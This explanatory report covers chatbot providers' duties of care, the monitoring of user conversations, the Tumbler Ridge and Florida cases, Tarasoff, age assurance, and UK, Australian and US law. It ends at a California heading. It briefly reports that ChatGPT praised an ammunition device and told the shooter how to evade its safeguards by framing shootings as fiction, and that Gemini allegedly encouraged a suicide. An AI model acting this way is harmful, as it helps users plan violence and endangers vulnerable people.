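# Duties of care and the monitoring of AI chatbot users

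## How chatbot providers see what users write, and what a duty of care is

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and doctors to patients. Legislators and people bringing lawsuits now argue that the companies that run AI chatbots, here called providers, owe one too, both to their users and to strangers whom a user might hurt. Providers include OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude. One way for a provider to meet such a duty is monitoring, in which software or people examine users' conversations or behaviour for signs of risk, age or rule-breaking. Monitoring also means that a company looks through what people believed they were writing in private. In two recent cases, providers found alarming conversations and made opposite decisions about what to do with them.

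### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, Canada, who had discussed gun violence with the chatbot. OpenAI considered reporting her to the police but decided against it because it found no imminent, credible plan to hurt others, according to *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. The company banned the account for breaking its usage rules, but she opened another.

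On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Six of the eight victims were children, and about 25 other people were injured, according to police figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI admitted in a letter quoted by Global News that it discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

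What the company understood in June 2025 is in dispute. OpenAI says the conversations fell short of its threshold for a police report. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes that threshold as requiring evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The B.C. government (2026) hired lawyers to sue over the failure to notify police. Its complaint, filed in California in September 2026, alleges that OpenAI's own reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leadership refused. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) notes that no court has tested this allegation. In the spring, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. DW reported that the provincial premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and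 yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that it would refer the same account to the police if it found it today.

*OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that school staff and students filed 30 lawsuits in California after victims' families had filed seven. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). The text of the conversations has also been disputed. On 3 December 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages on making explosives and other weapons, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (CP24, 2026).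 Before that order, the public knew of them mostly through the magazine Mother Jones, which reported that ChatGPT had called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. The logs may show how much of this OpenAI's reviewers had available in June 2025.

### The Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning, she wrote that she had a new gun and described the situation as a "last chance". Anthropic's safety systems flagged the messages and, because of their severity, passed them to human reviewers, who told the police. This account comes from the arrest report, as summarised in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed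 how it handled the conversation.

Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. According to the sheriff, she said afterwards that she uses AI like a "diary". Court records show that a felony charge was filed on 30 September under a Florida statute against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorist attack. The court assigned her a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November (Constantin, 2026, *You are never truly anonymous*).

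We cannot know from either case what the opposite decision would have led to. British Columbia claims in its complaint that one telephone call could have prevented the killings, but eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and a police visit in June might have changed a good deal or nothing. In Florida nobody was hurt, and it is unknown whether anyone would have been otherwise.

### The path of a message

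*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a user's message to a courtroom into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. More people gain access to the text as it moves through these stages, and the reason for reading it changes.

When a user sends a chatbot a message, it travels over an encrypted connection to the provider's servers, where the model processes it and produces a reply. The encryption stops eavesdroppers on the network from reading the message, but the provider has to decrypt it to answer it, and then usually keeps the conversation. Even if no person has read the conversation, the provider holds it in a form that its software can process and its authorised staff can read. Users may easily forget this because they were not writing to a person.

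In end-to-end encrypted messaging, which Signal and WhatsApp use between people, the sender's device encrypts each message so that only the devices in the conversation can read it. The company cannot search the contents for threats, though it may still learn who wrote to whom and when, and a recipient can always show the message to somebody. A chatbot does not fit this design because the provider's computer is the other party to the conversation. A user can instead run a model on a computer at home, and some firms process requests inside sealed hardware built to keep their own engineers out, but the mainstream chatbots do not work like that by default. Governments have at times pressed for software that would scan messages on the user's own phone before encryption. Cheon and colleagues cite researchers' warnings that this kind of scanning, proposed for finding child sexual abuse material,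 creates serious security and privacy risks.

The next stage is detection, in which a classifier, software that sorts text or behaviour into categories such as "threat" or "no threat", flags some conversations. Anthropic describes specialised classifiers that look for particular kinds of violation in real time. OpenAI sends flags to staff through AutoInvestigator, a channel on its internal messaging platform that it set up after a soldier used ChatGPT to plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025. An OpenAI investigator told the New York Times that the system raises an alert when a user's behaviour seems to be getting more frightening. The company then had 800 million weekly users, so software has to do nearly all of the monitoring. It sometimes produces false positives, meaning that it flags harmless people or messages as dangerous. Tim Marple,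 a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, gave as examples people writing fiction and researchers who invent threats to see how a chatbot handles them.

A flag does not guarantee further action. Lior describes a lawsuit against Google in which Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. He also alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that the company never restricted it.

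The review stage is the first time a person reads the conversation. Reviewers are employees or contractors who apply the company's internal criteria, and they may look beyond the flagged text. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, said his team tries to find out where the user lives, what else the user has posted, and whether the user appears to have the means to carry out the threat. His team has backgrounds in law enforcement, but it is much less clear whether chatbot reviewers in general have comparable training. Marple thinks the police, rather than reviewers, should decide what counts as a credible threat.

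OpenAI said it was cautious about reporting users to the police because an interrogation is distressing and the report may turn out to be nothing. Marple suspected another motive. A company that hands over a conversation also hands over its chatbot's replies, which may look bad.

If the reviewers decide to act, the conversation can leave the company through a referral or an alert. A referral gives the police the conversation or the user's details without a police request. An alert goes to a parent, a contact the user has chosen, or a crisis service. Cheon and colleagues separate the two because an alert mainly leads to care, whereas a referral can turn the conversation into an investigative lead or evidence. After a referral, police officers can read some or all of the conversation along with account information.

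American law mostly permits referrals without requiring them. The Stored Communications Act, written in 1986 with email in mind, generally forbids communications providers to disclose what their customers write, and police normally need a warrant to get it. Exceptions include the customer's consent and emergencies involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. Providers are required to report only apparent child sexual abuse material, once they actually know of it. It is uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre on internet law, has published the argument that it does, and that police therefore need a warrant for users' prompts and the model's responses. In the Tumbler Ridge order, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, but that ruling was about sealing court records and leaves the question open in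 other disputes. If courts decide that chatbots fall outside the Act, a provider's freedom to volunteer conversations to the police will depend much more on its own published policies.

Those policies are loose. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Its separate policy on government requests has a narrower exception for emergencies that involve imminent physical harm or death. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies and found that no company explained whether its broad or narrow provisions took precedence when they overlapped. None disclosed whether it tells users after it has referred them.

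In the last stage, prosecutors and courts use the text to punish harm or compensate for it rather than to prevent it. The Florida charge shows how important it can be who was able to read a message. The statute covers threats that someone sends "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". *Felony or free speech* (McArthur, 2022) quoted this wording when reporting on at least two dozen children arrested under the statute in Lee County. The wording would be hard to apply to a threat in a paper diary, but it applies more easily to one typed to a chatbot whose staff may read it. If a court agrees, the provider's monitoring is part of what makes the words a crime.

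Conversations also reach courts without any referral. After the Las Vegas explosion, in which the bomber died and seven bystanders were injured, an OpenAI investigator looked up the man's account and the company gave his chat logs to the police. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, with identifying details removed, to the news organisations and others suing it over copyright. The users who wrote those chats had done nothing to attract attention. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, anyone can read the logs once they are unsealed.

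### Negligence, foreseeability and knowledge

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence. In legal systems descended from English common law, negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by doing less than a reasonable person would have in the same position. They must also prove that the breach caused their injury, and that the injury is of a kind the law compensates.

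Whether someone owes a duty of care depends partly on whether harm was foreseeable. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have recognised it as a real possibility, even if they could not have predicted exactly when or how it would happen. This means a duty can be owed to strangers. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the leading British case, a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposed snail in it. She had not bought the drink and had no contract with the manufacturer. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer in that position still owes a duty to the eventual consumer, because carelessness in the factory would foreseeably injure whoever drank the contents.

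What a defendant could foresee depends on what it knew, and the law recognises two kinds of knowledge. Actual knowledge is what the company in fact knew. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats it as having known because it would have found out by taking reasonable care. Without constructive knowledge, a defendant could avoid liability by deliberately not looking. Van Rootselaar's two accounts illustrate the difference. OpenAI had actual knowledge of the first, because its systems flagged it and the company considered making a police report. OpenAI says it did not know about the second until after the shooting, so a claim based on that account would have to show that a reasonable company would have noticed a banned user coming back.

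Parliaments can also create a duty of care by statute. A regulator then typically enforces it with fines, whether or not any injured person sues.

### The Tarasoff case

People normally have no legal duty to stop someone else's violence just because they can foresee it. In most common-law jurisdictions, someone who overhears a threat in a bar and keeps quiet has broken no duty. The main exception is a special relationship, such as the one between a jailer and a prisoner. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* extended this exception to psychotherapists.

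Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told the people treating him that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They concluded that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police questioned him, found him rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar shot and stabbed her to death in 1969, and her parents sued the clinicians and the police.

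The California Supreme Court first ruled in 1974 that the therapists had a duty to warn. It reheard the case and in 1976 broadened this to a duty to protect. According to Lior's summary, therapists must use reasonable care to protect others when they determine, "or should determine", that a patient seriously threatens the safety of someone they could reasonably identify. The standard includes constructive knowledge, so a therapist could also be liable for failing to see a danger that a competent colleague would have seen. The court limited confidentiality, writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". It found that the police had no comparable duty, since they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff. The ruling came before any trial, so it established that therapists can owe this duty but did not decide whether these therapists had breached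 it.

California's legislature wrote a narrower version of the principle into statute in 1985. Therapists now have the duty when a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, which removes most of the guesswork. A 2013 amendment dropped the word "warn" from the duty's name, and therapists fulfill it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

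By Lior's count, 29 of the 50 states now impose a mandatory duty to warn or protect, and a therapist there who stays silent can be sued. Another 17 have a permissive rule, under which therapists may disclose a threat but need not. The other four recognise no such duty in any form. Of the states that do recognise it, ten base it on court decisions rather than legislation. If the Stored Communications Act applies to a chatbot provider, the provider is in roughly the same position as a therapist in a permissive state, because it may tell the police in an emergency and the Act does not penalise it for keeping quiet. The Tumbler Ridge cases directly raise the question of whether courts should impose something like the mandatory duty on providers.

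### Establishing a user's age

The legal standard of reasonable care depends on who needs protecting, and it is higher for children. Judge Corley described the Tumbler Ridge shooter as someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". Many online services have relied on users to reveal their own age, by entering a birth date or mentioning it, and anyone can lie about it. Age assurance means establishing a user's age or age band, and the more demanding methods fall into three kinds.

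Age verification relies on a document or a record. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie so that software can match the face, or a bank, card issuer or mobile operator confirms that its customer is an adult. This is the most exact method, and it requires data that identifies a person by name. To limit the exposure of this data, a provider can hire an outside firm to do the check and report back only whether the user is over 18. The outside firm then has the documents, at least for a while. People without identity documents or a bank account may be unable to pass.

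Age estimation software estimates a user's age from their face in a selfie or short video, without needing a name or a document. The estimate has a margin of error, which causes the most trouble near the legal age, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look much alike. Operators therefore often set the pass mark several years above the legal age and ask adults whose estimated age falls below it for a document. As a result, a young-looking adult can end up providing both a face scan and a passport.

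Age prediction, which Australian regulators call age inference, does not require users to submit anything. Software infers an age band from the hours of activity, the age of the account, the subjects the person raises and the way they write. The provider needs this data from every user, including adults, because it cannot know in advance who the children are, and it must keep monitoring users to keep predicting their ages. A provider whose software has classified a user as probably 14 will also find it hard to tell a court that it did not know the user might be a child.

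## What British and Australian law requires of chatbot providers

Britain and Australia both have laws that impose a duty to protect users. Ofcom enforces the duty in Britain, and the eSafety Commissioner enforces it in Australia. Legislators wrote these laws with social media in mind, where one person's post can harm another, and have since been adapting them to cover chatbots. Hardly any provision in either country orders a provider to read its users' conversations. Some provisions reward providers that search for harm, many let providers choose their method, and a few limit what the regulator may ask for.

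### The Online Safety Act

The main British law, the Online Safety Act 2023, grew out of a 2019 government white paper that proposed a single statutory duty of care, but Parliament passed a long list of narrower duties instead. They apply to "user-to-user services", where people can come across what other users post, and a parallel set applies to search services. A user-to-user provider must assess the risk of illegal content on its service and take proportionate steps against it. It must also let users report content and complain, consider free expression and privacy, and keep records. If children are likely to use the service, it must protect them from legal material that could harm them, such as content encouraging self-harm or eating disorders. The illegal content duties have applied since March 2025, and the whole Act should be in operation by mid-2027 (Woodhouse 2026, *The Online Safety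 Act*, House of Commons Library briefing).

In a risk assessment, the provider estimates how likely its users are to come across illegal content. A user-to-user provider must also consider whether people might use the service to commit or assist "priority offences", which include terrorism, child sexual abuse, and drugs and weapons offences. The provider then chooses measures in proportion to the risks it has found. The Act leaves that choice open, but a company can learn little about what people do on its service without looking, and it can hardly keep illegal content away from users by waiting for complaints. The internet lawyer Graham Smith (2025) argued in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* that these preventive duties are the kind of general monitoring obligation that the European Union's Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose.

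Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend measures for meeting the duties. According to Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, the Act makes these codes a "safe harbour", which means Ofcom must accept that a provider has complied if it adopts every measure that applies to it. A provider may choose other measures, but must record them and be ready to show that they work. When a code includes a scanning tool, providers therefore gain legal certainty by using it. They may lawfully decline, but they then risk enforcement if their own measures fall short. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to make other businesses withdraw their services from it or block access to it.

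Ofcom does not resolve individual complaints, though Woodhouse notes that it can use them to judge whether a service is doing enough. A British family in the position of the Tumbler Ridge families would still have to sue in negligence to get compensation.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

Whether the Act applies to a chatbot depends on its features. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a short guide for the public, a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that searches the web counts as a search service. One that lets users share its output with each other counts as a user-to-user service, as does a site where people build chatbot characters for others to talk to. A chatbot that publishes pornographic images, video or audio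 must check users' ages. The age-check rule does not mention text, so a companion chatbot, meaning one designed for ongoing social or emotional conversation, could write sexual messages without triggering it.

Whether British law covers a chatbot has little to do with how dangerous it is. In *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport concedes that two chatbots posing a similar risk can come with different protections. ChatGPT and Claude can both search the web, which probably brings them under the law as search services. A companion app that only talks can be left out altogether, even though its users may be lonelier and younger. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, X's built-in chatbot, but the department notes that Ofcom could not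 investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

If a chatbot is regulated as a search service, its provider's duties concern illegal material that users might encounter in the results. Someone who tells a web-searching chatbot about a planned shooting has not encountered any illegal material, so the search duties do not appear to require the provider to notice the plan. The Act provides for companies to report child sexual exploitation and abuse content to the National Crime Agency, but it has no equivalent for threats of violence. A British provider that found Van Rootselaar's conversations would therefore be about as free as OpenAI was not to report them.

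### "Highly effective" age checks

The Act is most prescriptive about age. Since the end of July 2025, services that publish pornography have had to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children out, and Ofcom applies this to pornography published through a chatbot too. Ofcom judges a method by its accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. It accepts photo identification matched to a face, facial age estimation, and checks through a bank, card issuer or mobile operator. It does not accept users' own declarations that they are over 18. Its examples do not include age prediction, but the list is not exhaustive. The British rule therefore encourages providers to check documents or scan faces before granting access, and gives them less reason to monitor what adults do afterwards.

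Elsewhere a provider can often avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. Ofcom's codes already expect services to make it difficult for strangers to contact children. Under changes that the government put before Parliament in November 2026, a provider that does not want to apply these protections to all its users should use highly effective age assurance to find the accounts that need them, according to the online safety minister's written statement, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). Protecting everyone will be expensive for companies that earn money from features unsuitable for children.

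### Searching for images nobody has seen before

British law uses the term "proactive technology" for tools used to look for harm without waiting for a complaint. The term covers software that identifies content, profiles users or detects suspicious behaviour, but not software that only examines a particular item after someone has reported it. It would include most of the monitoring described in the previous section, such as the classifiers that flagged the Tumbler Ridge and Florida accounts.

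Ofcom's first illegal content code, in December 2024, recommended only two such tools, both aimed at child sexual abuse material. One was hash matching, which reduces each image to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The other detected links to web addresses known to host such material. Both tools can find only material or addresses that someone has already identified. In 2025 Ofcom proposed extending hash matching to terrorist and intimate images, and requiring larger platforms to look for suitable technology to detect fraud and some other crimes and then use it. Smith doubted that a measure framed so loosely would meet the standard of clarity that human rights law requires when the state interferes with speech.

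The final version, which Ofcom submitted on 16 November 2026, is narrower. It amends four existing codes and adds a new one on proactive technologies for user-to-user services, according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). The new code recommends that certain platforms use software to detect abuse images that no one has previously identified. Unlike in hash matching, there is no known fingerprint to compare, so a classifier has to assess the picture itself and can mistake an innocent family photograph for abuse. Ofcom dropped automatic fraud detection. It told companies it had "a high degree of confidence" only in the tools for abuse images, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026).

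The new detection measures cover only content that users share publicly. For encrypted chats, Ofcom's revised guidance lets a platform judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms supported by a British police report. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". It declined to recommend client-side scanning (scanning on users' own devices) because the Act gives it no power over those devices. Martin says the detection rules do not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but a provider cannot avoid them merely by citing high costs or the need for a redesign.

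If neither House of Parliament objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the codes, which take effect 21 days later, probably in February 2027. The codes recommend that platforms ban users who share child abuse material. Murray expects Ofcom to consult in spring 2027 on extending proactive technology to more kinds of harm.

The new code has little immediate effect on chatbots. It applies to user-to-user services, so it excludes any chatbot that the Act covers only because it searches the web. It matters more as an indication of how Ofcom makes these decisions. Ofcom has recommended detection only where it trusts the tools and the material is plainly illegal, and it does not place comparable trust in any tool for identifying a dangerous person from a conversation. Critics on both sides are unhappy with the pace and direction. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, describes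 supporters of the Act who consider Ofcom timid and opponents who complain about privacy, over-removal and the burden on small forums. Ofcom replies that it must consult, gather evidence and respect human rights law before it recommends anything.

### Whether a conversation with a chatbot is private

The Online Safety Act's firmest privacy protection is in Schedule 4, which bars Ofcom's codes from recommending proactive technology to analyse user-generated content "communicated privately", or its metadata. Ofcom may recommend such technology for public content only if it is satisfied that the technology is proportionate to the risk, and it must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is.

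To decide whether content is communicated publicly or privately, section 232 of the Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consider how many people in the United Kingdom can access it through the service, what restrictions there are on who can access it, and how easily people can pass it on. Having to log in, pay or use a particular device does not count as a restriction. Ofcom's *Guidance on content communicated 'publicly' and 'privately' under the Online Safety Act* (2024) adds that labelling part of a service "private" does not make it so, because the decision depends on how the content is shared, regardless of its subject. A group chat with a very large membership is public even if every message is encrypted, while a small invitation-only channel is private even though its members could forward its messages.

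None of Ofcom's seven case studies involves a chatbot, but its factors are easy to apply to one. Normally only the user, or someone with the user's password, can open a ChatGPT conversation through the service. Ofcom asks how easily the recipients of a message can forward it, and here the only recipient is the provider's own software. The provider's staff may be able to read the text, but they don't do so through the service itself, and Parliament probably did not mean to count them. Ofcom's closest example is a video that a dating-app user sends to a single match, who has no means of forwarding it. Ofcom considers that video private. By these factors, an ordinary chatbot conversation is among the most private forms of online communication.

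These tests may never apply to standalone chatbots. Schedule 4 protects "user-generated content", which the Act defines as content that another user of the service may encounter. Nobody else can encounter a message to a standalone chatbot, and the chatbot is not another user, because a bot can count as a user only if someone other than the provider controls it. Section 232 has the same limitation because it covers communication "by means of a user-to-user service". On a literal reading, the Act protects a conversation that three friends have with a chatbot together, but not the same conversation if one of them has it alone.

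Parliament probably did not intend this. The drafters were addressing messages between people, and the 2023 duties gave Ofcom little reason to recommend scanning what someone types to a chatbot. A court or Ofcom might read the limit more generously than its wording suggests. But a conversation between one user and a chatbot currently has no clear statutory protection from such scanning, which will matter more if Parliament widens the duties.

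Schedule 4 also doesn't stop platforms from scanning private messages on their own initiative, subject to data protection law. It only limits what Ofcom may recommend. The Online Safety Act requires user-to-user providers to have "particular regard" to free expression and to privacy law when they choose safety measures, and section 33 places a matching duty on search services. Providers must weigh these concerns properly, but they can still decide to monitor. Providers of chatbots outside the Act don't have this duty.

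Section 121 is the only provision that lets Ofcom require companies to search private messages, and it is the Act's most explicit monitoring power. Ofcom can issue a notice ordering a company to use accredited software to find child sexual abuse material, including in private communications. Macdonald and Hall explain in *Publicising Terrorism in Private* that the power also covers terrorism content, but only where users have communicated it publicly. Ofcom can issue a notice only for technology that meets accuracy standards set by the government. Those standards came into force in September 2026, and Martin reported in November that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool.

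### Bringing in the remaining chatbots

The Grok affair persuaded ministers that the gap in the Online Safety Act was indefensible. In February 2026 the UK government (2026) announced an amendment to a crime bill that would let it require chatbots outside the Act to protect users from illegal content. The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on 29 April, according to *Online Safety*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The new law lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, which Parliament scrutinises much less than a new statute. Before the bill passed, Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported that the power would extend to any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content, and quoted a critic who objected to using powers that wide.

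According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, the power covers both illegal material that AI services generate and people's use of those services to commit or assist priority offences. These two parts have very different implications for monitoring. A provider can deal with much of the illegal output without keeping a file on any user, by training the model to refuse, filtering its replies, and testing the system before release. It is harder to prevent people from using a chatbot to prepare a crime this way, because a novelist and an attacker can ask the same question about chemicals or building entrances. Providers would therefore be tempted to examine the user as well as the reply.

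The government has so far emphasised the content that AI services produce. The consultation that DCMS opened on 8 December 2026 gives child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and encouragement of suicide as examples. It seeks views on which services to cover, including image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, and on what those services should have to do. Once in scope, a provider would have to assess the risk that its service produces illegal content and take steps to reduce it, and would face the same maximum fines as other providers in scope. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations later that year.

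These proposals could lead to monitoring. The department says that chatbots talk to one person "in private, often for hours at a time", and presents this as a problem for parents and regulators. The regulations may extend the illegal content duties to standalone chatbots without extending the Schedule 4 limit to solo conversations. Ofcom could then recommend proactive technology for a user's private conversations with a chatbot but not for a small group chat. A short clause treating conversations between a user and a chatbot as privately communicated would prevent this. Whether ministers include one is probably the most important privacy question in the consultation.

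The Crime and Policing Act also creates a new criminal offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A developer can comply by building the chatbot so that it doesn't generate that content, without examining users' messages.

### The planned British ban for under-16s

A second statute from April 2026, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, allows ministers to restrict children's access to social media, and the government intends to keep under-16s off it. In a debate quoted by Smith, a minister told MPs in November that the ban would cover user-to-user platforms "whose purpose is to enable online interaction", which have an algorithm and let users post material. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time does not fit that description, but X, which includes Grok, would. The Culture Secretary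 has since suggested that the ban might also cover online marketplaces with messaging, so its scope is not settled.

The ban will require platforms to distinguish 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, which requires some form of age assurance for many people. Photo identification is less useful at this boundary because many 16-year-olds have no driving licence or passport. The Act also lets ministers make rules on age verification and set the age at which children can consent to online services processing their data anywhere between 13 and 16, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. The minister's description does not mention reading conversations. The ban may still affect chatbots indirectly if teenagers who lose social media turn to companion apps that neither the ban nor the Online Safety Act covers.

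### Australia's codes and its minimum age

Australia already has a ban, which since 10 December 2025 has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. It applies to services with a significant purpose of enabling people to interact with each other online, so a standalone chatbot is outside it for the same reason as in Britain.

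The Australian rule lets platforms choose how to check age, within limits. A platform may not insist on government identity documents and must offer a reasonable alternative. It must also destroy personal information collected for the age check once that information has served its purpose. These safeguards are more specific than the British duty to have particular regard to privacy law. The eSafety Commissioner has told platforms that they need not verify every user's age, and has encouraged them to use what they already know about their account holders. The safeguards and this guidance spare most adults a document check, but they also make age prediction attractive to platforms, which replaces a single intrusive check with a mild, continuous one.

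Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 allows industry bodies to draft codes, which the Commissioner can register and enforce. The Age-Restricted Material Codes deal with content that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children, including pornography, high-impact violence, and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The codes that apply to chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026. Unlike the British Act, they apply whether or not a chatbot searches the web or connects users with each other, so they cover a one-to-one companion app that does neither.

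A provider's obligations depend on the risk that its chatbot will produce such material. Companion chatbots receive particular attention because some of their makers sell sexual or romantic conversation as a feature, and those companies must establish that their users are adults. The provider of a general-purpose assistant that already blocks explicit and self-harm content has fewer obligations, since a child who signs up will mostly get refusals. The codes therefore require age assurance for the riskiest products and let other providers choose between checking ages and restricting the chatbot for everyone. They do not require anyone to report dangerous users to the police. The maximum penalty for a breach is A$49.5 million, the same as under the minimum age rule.

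The Commissioner had already issued legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including the makers of Character.AI, in October 2025. The notices required them to explain how they protected children from sexual conversations and encouragement to self-harm. Such notices do not prescribe safeguards, but a company that has never looked at how children use its product will have trouble answering.

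### Australia's digital duty of care

Britain divided its duty of care into specific obligations, whereas Australia has adopted a duty of care by name. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026, after an independent review of Australia's Online Safety Act recommended an overarching duty. The law is too new to have been enforced, so its effect has to be judged from its design.

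The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2026) set out the bill's scope in its inquiry report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*. The bill combined a general duty with protections against seriously harmful material and conduct, additional protections for children, risk assessments, tools for users to control what they see, and higher penalties. It excluded some categories of material, and the committee's discussion of exclusions covered public health and harm reduction information, public interest material and religious material. Without an exclusion for harm reduction information, a cautious provider might block a drug user's question about overdoses.

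Proposed section 26 set out the standard of care, and the committee examined complaints about its clarity. Proposed section 26A listed matters to consider in deciding what the standard requires of a provider, including privacy and cost. This protects privacy less than Schedule 4 of the British Act, which excludes the scanning of private messages from Ofcom's codes, whatever the benefits. Section 26A would only require someone to weigh privacy against safety in each case, and the outcome would depend on who did so and when. A provider deciding in advance will think of the fine and the headlines after a death, while the loss of privacy is spread thinly over millions of people who may never hear of it.

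Section 26A can also help a provider that chooses not to monitor. If the Commissioner alleges that a company should have scanned every conversation, the company can cite the section to support its argument that the intrusion would have been unreasonable. A provider defending an American negligence claim has to make that argument to a court without the statute.

The bill also included powers over age assurance and access control. The committee considered whether these were proportionate, how they would affect privacy and data security, and whether they might keep people from using lawful services. The minimum age rule raised much the same concerns, but a general duty of care applies to a wider range of services, so more adults might have to prove their age.

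The bill dealt with design features that have "negative behavioural impacts", treating certain features as having such effects automatically, and an amendment addressed emotionally dependent use of chatbots. A provider could respond in two ways. It could look for dependent users by tracking how long people talk, how often they return late at night, and whether they describe the chatbot as their only friend, but it would then hold a detailed record of its loneliest customers. Or it could change the product, for instance by removing messages that plead with a user to stay or by making the chatbot end long sessions, which requires far less information about users. The amendment may reduce the incentive to monitor if the Commissioner accepts design changes as sufficient, but providers will have to monitor users if she expects them to identify and help individuals.

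The bill also covered outside scrutiny, through schemes giving researchers access to data and through "sock puppets", invented accounts that behave like a particular kind of user. A tester can pose as a lonely 13-year-old and record a companion chatbot's replies, which provides evidence about the product without anyone reading a real child's conversation.

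## What American statutes and lawsuits demand of chatbot providers

The United States has no national law resembling the British or Australian statutes. No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that Congress should pass one. The pressure on providers comes from state legislatures, which have written rules for companion chatbots, and from lawsuits that families and state attorneys general are bringing under much older law.

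Early in 2026, legislators in 34 states were considering 98 chatbot bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had passed by September. The laws of California, New York and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a provider to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and to point that user to crisis help. Detection requires software that examines what people type, so all twelve laws require some monitoring. They differ considerably in what must happen after detection and in how much a provider must find out about its users' ages.

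### California

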